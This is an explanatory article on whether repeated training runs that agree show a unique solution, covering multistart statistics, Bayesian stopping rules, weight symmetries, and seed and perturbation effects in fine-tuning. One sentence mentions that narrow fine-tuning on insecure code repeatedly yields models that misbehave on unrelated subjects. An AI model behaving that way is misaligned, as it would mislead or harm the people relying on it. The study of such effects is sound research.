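# Do repeated training runs that reach the same behaviour show a unique solution?

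## Random restarts, training seeds and what counts as one solution

In numerical optimisation, a random restart is a new run of the same search from a randomly chosen starting point. When many restarts end at the same point, people take this as evidence that the point is easy to reach and, more boldly, that it is the only possible endpoint. Similarly, researchers train a neural network several times, changing only the random seed, find that the finished models behave alike, and conclude that the data and training method determine a single solution. The statistics of restarts are well understood, but it is less clear how much of them applies to neural networks, and the answer depends a good deal on what "one solution" means.

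### Loss, valleys and restarts

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on the training data with a given setting of the weights. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest loss anywhere, while a local minimum has the lowest loss among nearby settings. Gradient descent looks for a minimum by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Computing the slope of the loss over all the data takes a lot of computation, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples. These estimates are noisy, and *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, points out that the noise can move a run out of a local minimum.

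The same chapter uses the function $f(x) = x\cos(\pi x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 2, which has two valleys. The shallow valley reaches its lowest point, about −0.18, near $x = -0.27$, and the deep one reaches about −1.05 near $x = 1.09$. A hilltop near $x = 0.27$ separates them. With small enough steps, plain gradient descent ends in the shallow valley if it starts to the left of the hilltop and in the deep one if it starts to the right. A minimum's **basin** is the set of starting points from which a given deterministic search ends at that minimum. The shallow valley's basin takes up about 42% of the interval and the deep valley's about 58%.

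**Multistart** means running a local search from many random starting points and recording which minimum each run reaches. Žilinskas, Gillard and colleagues (2021), in *Multistart with early termination of descents*, call it seemingly the oldest method of global optimisation. In the version described by Lagaris and Tsoulos (2007) in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization*, each round draws a point uniformly at random from the search region, runs a deterministic local search from it, and adds the resulting minimum to a list if it is new. The rounds repeat until a stopping rule applies. Because the search is deterministic, every starting point belongs to exactly one basin. Because the points are drawn uniformly, the chance that a run ends at a given minimum, its **capture probability**, equals its basin's share of the region's volume. The fraction of runs that end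 at that minimum therefore estimates this share without plotting the function.

On the two-valley function, three restarts all land in the same valley about 27% of the time, and ten do so about 0.4% of the time. Three agreeing restarts are therefore weak evidence against a second valley, and ten are good evidence, provided the second valley is about as big as the one in this function. If a valley fills only a thousandth of the search volume, Žilinskas and colleagues calculate that it takes 2,995 random starts to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1985), in *Bayesian Stopping Rules For Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, treated the minima found so far as a random sample and derived Bayesian estimates of how many remain unseen. Even so, they wrote that when the number of minima is unknown, restarts can never give an "absolute guarantee" of having found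 the lowest.

### Fine-tuning and what the seed changes

A pretrained model has already been trained on a large, general body of data, usually text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter. The adapted model replaces a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than $W_0$. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000.

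The **seed** is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Everything else about the run (starting model, data, objective, optimiser, settings, length) is the **recipe**, and a **rerun** is another run of the same recipe with a different seed. The seed controls different things in different recipes. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, 2,100 times across four datasets. Their seeds set the order of the training data and the initial weights of one new output layer, which held 0.0006% of the parameters. All the other weights started at their pretrained values in every run.

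Multistart draws its starting points uniformly from the whole search region, whereas reruns of a fine-tuning recipe all start from practically the same point. The difference is greater with LoRA. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, and *BaLoRA* (2026) still gives this as the usual choice. The product $BA$ is then zero, so every rerun begins as exactly the same function, and the seed changes only the path that training takes from there.

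Small differences at the start can still have large effects. On two of the small datasets that Dodge and colleagues used, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that learned the task and one of runs that diverged and did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The seed's effect also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that accuracy across five seeds had a variance of 12.83 on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and 0.07 on QQP, a test of spotting duplicate questions. Five is a fairly typical number of seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three, notes that comparisons across many seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is so expensive.

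### The argument, premise by premise

An **outcome label** is the rule by which someone counts two finished runs as the same or different, for example equal accuracy on a test. **Agreeing runs** all receive the same label. The inference from agreeing runs to a single solution then looks like this:

1. The runs are independent draws from a known distribution of starting points.
2. The starting point determines where a run ends.
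3. Runs with equal labels have reached equal solutions.
4. The draws cover the alternatives of interest.
5. Therefore, many agreeing runs show that there is one solution.

For multistart on a function of a few variables, premises 1 and 2 hold by construction, because the experimenter draws the starting points and the search is deterministic. Premise 3 is easy to satisfy, because anyone can compare the coordinates of two end points, so only premise 4 needs careful thought.

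With neural networks, none of the four premises can be taken for granted. Random data order breaks premise 2 in its literal form. An outcome still has a capture probability under a given training recipe, but that probability is no longer the volume of a basin. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is a claim about solutions nobody has seen yet. It has to mean that every alternative that matters has a high enough capture probability that this many runs would probably have reached it.

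The conclusion that no other solution exists is also stronger than many people need. Someone who wants to predict the next rerun only needs to know that the training recipe reaches the same solution most of the time.

Premise 3 depends heavily on the choice of label. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) illustrate this with an experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned a model with LoRA to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, varying only the seed, which set the initial value of $A$ and the order of the data.

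| Seed | Accuracy (%) | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 1.00 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 1.00 |

If the label is the language of the reasoning, all three runs agree. If it is accuracy to within a point, seeds 42 and 44 agree and seed 43 is the odd one out. Yet seed 42 leaves out the requested final line about three times as often as seed 44, so even that pair comes apart under a third label. "Do the reruns agree?" has no answer until someone fixes the label. (With only three runs, the table also says little about how common results like seed 43's are.)

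### Three levels of uniqueness

"One solution" can mean one setting of the weights, one function from inputs to outputs, or one pattern of behaviour on a given test. Equal weights give equal functions, and equal functions give equal behaviour on every test, but neither converse holds. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) similarly distinguish changes to the weights that preserve the output on every input from changes that preserve it only on some of the data, and from changes that preserve only the average loss over a data distribution. They warn that networks that match only in average loss may not perform similarly on data from outside that distribution.

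A test score is an especially coarse label. Suppose two classifiers each get 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. They may make the same ten mistakes, or they may have no mistakes in common, in which case they disagree on 20 questions despite having identical scores.

At the level of weights, uniqueness fails for a trivial reason. Take a network with one layer of $n$ hidden units, the intermediate values between input and output:

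$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Each unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, an offset $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The order of terms in a sum doesn't affect its value, so swapping units 1 and 2, along with all their weights, changes the list of weights but not the function. For instance, $2\max(0,x) + 3\max(0,-x)$ and $3\max(0,-x) + 2\max(0,x)$ are the same function but correspond to different points in weight space.

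The $n$ distinct units in a hidden layer can be ordered in $n!$ ways, and if one ordering is a minimum, so are all the others, with exactly the same loss. Ten units therefore give 3,628,800 equivalent minima. The counts multiply across hidden layers, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) sets out, so two layers of ten units give about 13 trillion.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes a rescaling symmetry alongside permutation. If $\sigma$ is the common function $\max(0, z)$, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. This produces a continuous family of equivalent settings. Lagaris and Tsoulos restrict their analysis to functions with finitely many minima, so their statistics cannot apply to the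 raw weights of such a network without some rule for grouping equivalent settings. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have symmetries of both kinds. Zhao and colleagues show that one can reorder their attention heads and transform the matrices inside each head without altering the output. LoRA adapters have them too, because for any invertible matrix $G$ of the right size, $BG^{-1}$ and $GA$ give the same product as $B$ and $A$.

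Fine-tuning runs may never reach these copies. Reruns from one pretrained model start with their hidden units in the same order, and a short run is unlikely to reshuffle them. The final weights could therefore be close together in every rerun even though trillions of equally good minima exist elsewhere, so agreement between reruns doesn't show that the solution is unique. This is harmless when the other minima all compute the same function, but it matters if some compute a different one.

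### When the mathematics proves uniqueness

Restarts are unnecessary for some problems, such as minimising a strictly convex function that has a minimum. A function is strictly convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph lies strictly above the graph in between. Suppose such a function had two local minima. Starting from the higher one, or from either if they were equally low, the graph would fall immediately on the way towards the other, so the starting point would not be a local minimum after all. A strictly convex function therefore has at most one local minimum, and if it has one, that is the unique global minimum, as *Basics of convex functions* states. Some strictly convex functions have no minimum. One is $e^{-x}$, which keeps decreasing as $x$ grows and which Davenport (2021) uses in lecture notes as an example of a function with no minimiser.

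Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear model, does have a minimum. It chooses coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

$$\lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the targets, and $\lambda > 0$ sets a penalty on large coefficients. Setting the slope to zero gives $(X^\top X + \lambda I)\beta = X^\top y$. The matrix $X^\top X$ has no negative eigenvalues, and adding $\lambda I$ raises each of them by $\lambda$, so all are positive and the matrix is invertible. There is exactly one solution, $\beta = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. The proof uses only the form of the loss, and a thousand agreeing restarts would add nothing to it.

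*Ridge Regression* notes that without the penalty there can be infinitely many solutions. For example, if a linear model with two coefficients is fitted to a single data point with inputs (1, 1) and target 2, every pair with $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2$ fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes both coefficients by the same amount at each step, so their difference stays fixed. Started from (0, 0), it always ends at (1, 1), however often the run is repeated. Started from (3, 0), it ends at (2.5, −0.5), which gives the same prediction on the training point but predicts 2.5 instead of 1 for the input (1, 0). Reruns that share a starting point can therefore agree perfectly even though infinitely many other functions fit the data equally well.

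Neural network losses are not generally convex, so the premises need checking against evidence. The evidence on premise 1 comes from functions with known minima, which show how well restarts sample a space. For premise 2, it comes from training runs that start from the same weights but end in different places. For premise 3, it comes from a hundred BERT models that performed alike on one test but differently on another, and from networks that behave alike but differ internally. For premise 4, it comes from solutions that ordinary seeds do not reach. All four premises matter when narrow fine-tuning, for example on insecure code, repeatedly produces models that misbehave on subjects far from their training.

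## Repeated searches on functions whose minima are known

The inference from agreeing runs is most likely to hold for ordinary functions of a few variables, because its first two premises are true by construction. Mathematicians already know where the lowest point of a standard test function lies, so it is easy to check whether the restarts found it. Statisticians have also worked out what probability a given number of agreeing runs supports in this setting. For four or five runs, their methods give probabilities from about 0.1 to above 0.99. Some of that spread arises because the methods estimate different things, and most of the rest comes from different assumptions about unseen minima.

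### From starting points to counts

Suppose a function has $k$ minima, and write $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ for their capture probabilities, which under uniform starts are their basins' shares of the search region. Then $n$ independent searches behave like $n$ rolls of a loaded die with $k$ faces, and the numbers of times the minima turn up follow a multinomial distribution:

$$P(n_1,\dots,n_k)=\frac{n!}{n_1!\cdots n_k!}\,\theta_1^{n_1}\cdots\theta_k^{n_k}.$$

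For example, in five searches of the two-valley function from the previous section, the probability that three end in the deep valley and two in the shallow one is $10 \times 0.58^3 \times 0.42^2$, or about 0.34.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan point out that the starts can follow any fixed distribution, not only a uniform one, as long as $\theta_i$ is defined as the probability that distribution gives to basin $i$. The same mathematics therefore applies to training runs, with capture probabilities in place of volumes, provided the runs are independent draws from one recipe.

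Estimating the $\theta_i$ would be routine if $k$, the number of minima, were known. But the experimenter knows neither $k$ nor which $\theta_i$ belongs to a given minimum. In Boender and Rinnooy Kan's example, eight searches find one minimum five times, another twice and a third once. The function might have three minima with counts (5, 2, 1), or six with counts (0, 5, 0, 1, 2, 0), and the experimenter would see the same thing. Boender and Rinnooy Kan therefore add up the probabilities of all the labelled outcomes that look alike.

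Maximum likelihood, which picks the $k$ and $\theta_i$ that make the data most probable, doesn't settle how many minima there are. If all $n$ runs agree, a single minimum makes that outcome certain, but a thousand minima can make it arbitrarily close to certain if one basin fills almost the whole region. The data alone can't distinguish these cases, so estimating $k$ requires other information. Zieliński (1981), in *A statistical estimate of the structure of multi-extremal problems*, used a Bayesian estimate of both $k$ and the volumes, and Boender and Rinnooy Kan extended it. Forty years after Zieliński's paper, Žilinskas and colleagues wrote that there had been very little progress on the problem since.

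### Five agreeing runs under a flat prior

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, the probability given to each possibility before the runs begin. Boender and Rinnooy Kan give every value of $k$ from 1 upwards the same weight. Given $k$, they treat every division of the region among the $k$ basins as equally probable.

This second choice has a handy consequence: for a given $k$, every possible list of counts is equally likely. Five searches on a function with two minima can split in six ways, from 5–0 to 0–5. Two of those six are unanimous, so the chance of five agreeing runs is 1/3. With three minima there are 21 possible lists, three of them unanimous, and the chance is 1/7. In general, $n$ searches on a function with $k$ minima all agree with probability

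$$L_n(k)=\frac{k}{\binom{n+k-1}{n}}=\frac{n!\,k!}{(n+k-1)!}.$$

Since every $k$ had the same weight to begin with, the posterior probability of a single minimum (its probability given the runs) is $L_n(1)$ divided by the sum of $L_n(k)$ over all $k$. The numerator is 1. The sum telescopes, because

$$L_n(k)=U_k-U_{k+1},\qquad U_k=\frac{n!\,k!}{(n-2)\,(n+k-2)!},$$

and $U_k$ shrinks to zero when $n$ is at least 3. The sum is therefore $U_1 = n/(n-2)$, and

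$$P(\text{only one minimum}\mid n\text{ agreeing runs})=\frac{n-2}{n}.$$

That gives a 0.33 probability that there is only one minimum after three agreeing runs, 0.50 after four, 0.60 after five, 0.80 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. After five runs, the remaining 0.40 is made up of 0.20 for two minima, 0.09 for three and 0.11 for four or more. The probability is undefined after two agreeing runs because the sum is then infinite.

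When the searches have found $w$ different minima, the same reasoning gives the probability that there are no others:

$$P(k=w\mid n,w)=\prod_{i=1}^{w}\frac{n-1-i}{n-1+i}.$$

For the eight searches that found three minima, this is $\frac{6}{8}\times\frac{5}{9}\times\frac{4}{10}$, or 1/6. The posterior expected number of minima, $w(n-1)/(n-w-2)$, is 7. How often each minimum turned up makes no difference, so counts of 5, 2 and 1 give the same results as 3, 3 and 2.

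A related formula gives the expected share of the region that belongs to the minima already found:

$$\frac{(n-w-1)(n+w)}{n(n-1)}.$$

This is also the probability that the next search will end at one of them. For five agreeing runs it is 0.90, so a sixth run will probably agree. Under the same prior, the probability that there is nothing else to find is only 0.60. After ten agreeing runs the two probabilities still differ, at 0.98 and 0.80. Predicting the next rerun therefore takes far fewer runs than ruling out other solutions.

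### The chance that the best minimum found is the lowest

Most people who restart a search want to find the lowest minimum and don't care how many minima there are. In *Parallel Competing Algorithms in Global Optimization*, Bolton (2000) adopted a rule for this purpose that Snyman and Fatti had devised for their own search method, and presented its proof.

Suppose $r$ of the $n$ searches have reached the lowest minimum found so far, and let $\alpha$ be that minimum's capture probability. The prior for $\alpha$ is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, whose density is proportional to $\alpha^{a-1}(1-\alpha)^{b-1}$. With $a=b=1$ the prior is flat between 0 and 1. Given $\alpha$, the count $r$ is binomial, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters $a+r$ and $b+n-r$.

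Now let $\alpha^*$ be the capture probability of the true global minimum. All $n$ searches miss it with probability $(1-\alpha^*)^n$. Snyman and Fatti assume that the global minimum is at least as easy to reach as any other, so that $\alpha^*\ge\alpha$. The chance of missing it is then at most $(1-\alpha)^n$, and averaging this over the posterior for $\alpha$ gives

$$P(\text{best found is global})\;\ge\;1-\frac{(n+a+b-1)!\,(2n-r+b-1)!}{(2n+a+b-1)!\,(n-r+b-1)!}.$$

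If all four searches agree and the prior is flat, the right-hand side is $1-\frac{5!\,4!}{9!}=1-\frac{1}{126}$, or 0.992. Boender and Rinnooy Kan's model gives 0.50 for the same four runs.

The two figures are compatible because they are probabilities of different claims. The 0.50 is the probability that the function has exactly one minimum, while the 0.992 is the probability that it has no minimum lower than the one found, which can be true even if it has a hundred shallower minima. The assumptions also differ. Snyman and Fatti assume from the outset that there is no lower minimum with a tiny basin, which is the kind four searches would miss. If a function's global minimum has a basin of 1% and one other minimum has the remaining 99%, four searches all end at the wrong minimum 96% of the time, and the formula still gives 0.992. For training runs, the matching assumption would be that any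 solution worth worrying about is at least as easy to reach as the one already seen.

The formula also overstates the probability that the best minimum found is the global one, even when its assumption holds. The posterior for $\alpha$ already uses the $n$ results, but the proof then treats the same $n$ searches as if they were still to come. The formula therefore computes the chance that $n$ *further* searches would hit the current best minimum at least once. After a single search, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the minimum found is the global one.

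A function with two minima shows the size of the error. Suppose the prior on how their basins divide the region is flat, and the global minimum has the larger basin, as the assumption requires. Four runs that agree have then found the wrong minimum only if its basin covers less than half the region. The posterior probability of this is $(1/2)^5$, or 3.1%, whereas the formula gives at most 0.8%. The formula can be further off for a particular function. On the two-valley function, whose global minimum does have the larger basin, four searches that agree have found the shallow valley about 22% of the time.

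Both methods use only how often each minimum was found. Betrò and Schoen (1987), in *Sequential stopping rules for the multistart algorithm in global optimisation*, built a statistical model of the values at the optima, so the decision to stop also depends on how good the optima are.

### What the runs show without a prior

Some conclusions need no prior. If everything other than the expected outcome has a combined capture probability of $p$, then $n$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

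$$p=1-0.05^{1/n},$$

the largest chance of a different outcome that $n$ agreeing runs leave open at the usual 95% confidence level. For five runs it is 0.45, so five agreeing seeds are compatible with a recipe that does something else almost half the time. It takes 59 agreeing runs to get the bound under 5% and 299 to get it under 1%.

| Agreeing runs | 95% upper bound on the chance of another outcome, no prior | Expected chance that the next run differs, flat prior |
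|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.2% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.02% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 0.002% |

An upper bound is higher than an average, but that explains only part of the gap between the columns. The numbers in the last column are small mostly because of the flat prior on $k$. This prior gives exactly one minimum the same weight as any other number of minima, and with one minimum the chance of a different result is zero. After a hundred agreeing runs, 98% of the posterior probability is on there being one minimum.

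The bound also assumes that someone named the expected outcome before the runs. If any unanimous result would have counted as agreement, two equally likely outcomes produce five agreeing runs one time in 16. That is more than 5%, so five agreeing runs don't rule out an even split at the 5% level.

de Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, reviews several rules for deciding when to stop restarting. One of them, due to Corominas, fixes the number of runs in advance with the formula above. Another approach starts from the Good–Turing estimate, under which the chance that the next draw is something new is roughly the share of draws whose outcome has turned up exactly once. For the eight searches with counts 5, 2 and 1, that share is 1/8. For agreeing runs it is useless, since it drops to zero as soon as the second run matches the first. de Amorim warns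 that the estimate is erratic in small samples and combines it with other bounds.

One of those bounds needs hardly any assumptions. Before the results are known, each of $r$ independent runs is equally likely to beat all the others, so the last is a strict improvement with probability at most $1/r$. By summing these probabilities, de Amorim shows that the total number of runs must grow by a factor of more than $e$, about 2.7, before we should expect another improvement. A long stretch without improvement is therefore normal even when a better minimum exists.

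### How the prior decides

How strongly agreeing runs support a unique minimum depends on the alternative. If a function has one minimum, five runs are certain to agree. If it has a second minimum with a capture probability of 1%, all five runs miss it with probability $0.99^5$, or 0.951. The agreement therefore favours uniqueness by a factor of $1/0.951$, or 1.05. Someone who began at even odds would end at 51 to 49. Reaching a factor of 20 would take 299 agreeing runs.

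The same five runs are much stronger evidence against a second minimum with a large basin. If two minima split the region evenly, five searches agree 1/16 of the time, so agreement favours uniqueness by a factor of 16. De Amorim describes a rule by Ohsaki and Yamakawa that compares the hypothesis that the searches have found every optimum with the hypothesis that one remains, using the sizes of the basins already found to estimate the size of the missing one. For $n$ agreeing runs, the ratio is $(1/2)^n$, or about 0.03 for five. The apparent strength of this evidence depends on the rule's assumption that the unseen minimum would be as easy to reach as the one found.

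In a separate paper, *Bayesian Multinomial Estimation of Animal Population Size*, Boender and Rinnooy Kan worked out how far the result depends on the prior for the volumes. They estimate how many animals live in a closed population by catching them one at a time, marking them and letting them go. This is mathematically the same as multistart, with animals in place of minima and catch probabilities in place of basin volumes. They replace the flat prior on the volumes with a family that has one adjustable parameter, called $c$ here. (The paper calls it $a$, but it is unrelated to the $a$ in Snyman and Fatti's rule.) Setting $c=1$ gives the flat prior. A large $c$ makes nearly equal volumes likely, while a $c$ below 1 favours one or a few large basins and many tiny ones.

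For $n$ agreeing runs and equal weight on every $k$, their general formula makes the posterior probability of $k$ minima proportional to

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{c+j}{ck+j}.$$

With five agreeing runs, the probability of a single minimum is 0.92 for $c=100$, 0.60 for $c=1$ and 0.13 for $c=0.1$. The runs and the prior on the number of minima are the same in each case, and only the guess about how unequal the basins are changes. If the basins are nearly equal, five runs would probably have found a second minimum if there were one. If one basin is usually much larger than the rest, five runs are likely to agree whether or not there are other minima.

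In the paper that introduced their stopping rules, Boender and Rinnooy Kan remark that the initial prior matters less as the number of searches grows. Their animal example suggests that its effect can shrink slowly. An earlier researcher had caught butterflies 435 times and seen 341 different ones. With $c=100$, Boender and Rinnooy Kan estimate a population of 876, with a 95% interval from 730 to 1,033. With $c=1$, they estimate 1,626, with an interval from 1,292 to 1,946, which doesn't overlap the first. They end by asking how many butterflies there were, but don't answer.

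They also tried an imaginary population of 500 animals, all equally easy to catch. After 1,000 captures, which on average turn up 433 different animals, $c=100$ gives an estimate of 503. The flat prior gives 765, with an interval from 703 to 830, so even an average of two captures per animal isn't enough to correct a prior that is wrong about the catch probabilities. If the animals differed greatly in how easy they were to catch, they note, a large $c$ would instead give too low an estimate. Underestimating matters more for agreeing runs, because someone who wrongly expects equal basins will declare the search complete too soon.

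### How the estimates fare on functions with known answers

Boender and Rinnooy Kan tested their model on seven standard functions with two to ten minima. They found that on each function, the number of searches had to roughly double before another minimum appeared. The expected number of minima settled at the true value at about the time the searches had found them all. It settled more slowly on the functions with only two or three minima, where they thought a prior that treats every number of minima as equally likely might be less appropriate.

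Each of the four stopping rules compared weighs the effort of further searches against a penalty for stopping too early. The rule with a fixed penalty for missing any minimum ran the longest, and the one with a penalty proportional to the unexplored volume stopped first. On the function with ten minima, only the fixed-penalty rule ran long enough to find all ten, but it ran twice as long as necessary.

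A simpler rule of theirs is to stop once the expected number of minima, rounded to the nearest whole number, equals the number found. This works out to about $2w^2+3w+2$ searches, or 92 for a function with six minima. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) considers this rule for a function whose six minima are the places in a crystal where an extra atom can settle. Random searches that stopped under the rule would fail to find all six in about a third of the trials. The product formula predicts this. When 92 searches have found six minima, it gives a probability of only 0.63 that there are no others, even though the estimated number remaining rounds to zero.

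Žilinskas and colleagues provide a larger check, although they had a different purpose. They generated random functions of 50 or 100 variables and ran 1,000 searches on each, stopping most searches once it was clear which basin they were in. In one family, each function had 20 minima. If 1,000 searches have found 20 minima, the product formula gives a probability of about 0.66 that there are no others. The searches found all 20 on 60 of the 100 functions in 100 dimensions, and on 95 of the 100 in 50 dimensions. For another family, with 50 minima in 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.08, but the searches found all 50 on 34 of the 100 functions. The flat prior's estimate was close in one of the three cases and too low in the other two. None of these cases involved only a few runs or a function with one very large basin.

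K-means clustering is a more practical example. It sorts data into groups around movable centres, and the result depends on where the centres start, so people usually restart it. In a benchmark by Fränti and Sieranoja, cited by de Amorim, 100 restarts cut the share of wrong clusters from about 15% to 6%. A few restarts were enough when the groups overlapped heavily, but even a large number could fail when the groups were well separated. Restarts can therefore fail on data that look easy to a person, and someone choosing the number of restarts may not know how much the groups overlap.

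Bolton ran the clearest test of a stated confidence level. Snyman and Fatti's rule stops the restarts once the calculated probability that the best minimum found is the global one reaches a chosen level, such as 0.99. Bolton applied the rule to 12 standard functions with known global minima, using the Polak–Ribière method, a common gradient-based local search. Bolton ran 100 independent trials on each function and counted a trial as a failure if the rule stopped it before it had found the global minimum. The results below are for the flat prior ($a=b=1$).

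| Stated probability of success | Failures in 1,200 trials | Failure rate | Failure rate the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 113 | 9.4% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 49 | 4.1% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 19 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 0.83% | 0.01% |
| 0.99999 | 2 | 0.17% | 0.001% |

Bolton cites the falling number of failures as a sign that the rule works generally, and it does work for someone who just wants the right answer more often. Raising the stated confidence from 0.99 to 0.99999 cut the failures from 49 to 2 and took about three times the computation. But the formula's probabilities become less accurate as the stated confidence rises. Failures are about four times as common as the rule allows at 0.99, and more than 80 times as common at 0.9999. Changing the prior had some effect. At 0.99, there were 156 failures with $a=5$ and $b=1$, and 25 with $a=1$ and $b=10$.

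Bolton breaks down the failures by function for $a=1$ and $b=5$. With that prior and the same local search, there were 44 failures at 0.99, with 20 on the two-variable Griewank function, 24 on the Rastrigin function and none on the other ten functions. Three other methods that Bolton built from local searches showed the same pattern, and across all four methods these two functions produced 178 of the 180 failures. An average failure rate over the whole set therefore doesn't describe any of the functions in it, because the rule failed roughly a fifth of the time on these two and almost never on the other ten.

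Both functions are shallow bowls covered in ripples. In Bolton's version, the Rastrigin function is

$$f(x,y)=x^2+y^2-\cos(18x)-\cos(18y).$$

The Rastrigin function's global minimum, −2, is at the origin. Its four next-lowest minima, at about −1.88, lie about 0.35 from the origin along the axes, one in each direction. The Griewank function is similar, with a global minimum of 0 at the origin and four equal minima of about 0.15 arranged symmetrically around it.

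The symmetry probably explains the failures. A program that Bolton prints for a parallel version of the method compares function values to decide whether a search has reached the current best minimum, so it counts four different points with the same value as one outcome. Even if each of the four has a basin no larger than the global minimum's, together they can be about four times as easy to reach as the global minimum. This breaks the assumption that the best outcome is the easiest to reach, although the assumption may well hold for each minimum separately.

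A rough calculation gives failure rates similar in size to those in Bolton's trials. When each minimum is hard to hit and the number of searches is large, the rule's formula with $a=1$ simplifies to $1-(1/2)^{r+1}$, so the rule stops after six hits on the best value at a stated probability of 0.99, and after nine at 0.999. Suppose the central basin and its four neighbours are equally large. The first six searches to land in any of the five will all miss the centre with probability $(4/5)^6$, or 26%, and the first nine with probability 13%. Bolton's trials with the Polak–Ribière search failed 20% and 24% of the time at 0.99, and 8% and 4% at 0.999. These rates are somewhat lower than the calculated ones, as they would be if the central basin were a little larger than its neighbours.

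Comparing only the values that searches reach can also hide the fact that a function has several lowest points. The Branin function has three separate minima, all equally low. In ten of Bolton's trials on it with another local search, called BFGS, the rule needed an average of four searches, all in agreement, and never failed to find the lowest value. But the searches agreed only in value, so their agreement doesn't show that the function has a single lowest point.

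The number of minima was a poor guide to difficulty. The ten-variable Griewank function has a few thousand minima in its search region, yet the Polak–Ribière search had no failures in the 100 trials at a stated probability of 0.99. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidate points from the better old ones, missed the function's global minimum in all 100 trials. Raising the stated probability from 0.95 to 0.9999 gave the algorithm many more restarts, but it still failed in every trial.

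## Training runs that start from the same weights and end apart

In multistart, a local search that starts twice from the same point reaches the same minimum both times. Ordinary neural network training runs that start from the same weights can end at different ones, because each run draws its own random batches. Even when two copies of a network see the same data in the same order, they can start with practically identical weights and finish far apart.

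### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the differences between runs. Their main network was a 14-layer ResNet, a common design for image recognition. It correctly classified about 90% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it 100 times for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. One source was cuDNN, a software library for graphics chips whose fastest routines give very slightly different results each time they run.

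| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The result in the last row explains the others. Summers and Dinneen fixed every source of randomness, then changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, about half a billionth in their example. In the run they describe in detail, accuracy differed from that of the unchanged run by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the two accuracies were close again, at 90.12% and 90.0%. But across 100 such runs,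 pairs disagreed on as many images as if each run had started from completely new weights. Any change to the weights causes at least this much variation, so the source of the change hardly matters.

A linear model doesn't show this instability. Its loss is convex, and when Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of its weights, training stayed close to its original path and no test prediction changed. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. The size of the effect also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that their network classified with 99% accuracy, one-bit changes made pairs of runs disagree on 0.30% of the test images, compared with 0.56% when everything varied. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder set of photographs, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%.

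### Perturbing a copy

Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when in training a network is this sensitive, and whether pretrained networks are sensitive too. Their experiment goes as follows:

1. Take a network with random or pretrained weights and train it up to some step $t$.
2. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the copy's weights.
3. Train both to the end on the same batches in the same order, with the same random changes to the images.
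4. Measure how far apart they finish.

They also switched off the hardware's randomness and checked that two unperturbed copies finish identical, so any difference at the end must come from the perturbation. In earlier experiments of this kind, the copies received different random batches from step $t$ onwards, which made it impossible to separate the effect of the noise from the sensitivity of training itself.

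The size of a perturbation is relative to the network's weights at initialisation, so a 1% perturbation is about a hundredth as large as those weights. A "batch" perturbation points in the direction of one extra training step on fresh data, and a "Gaussian" perturbation points in a random direction.

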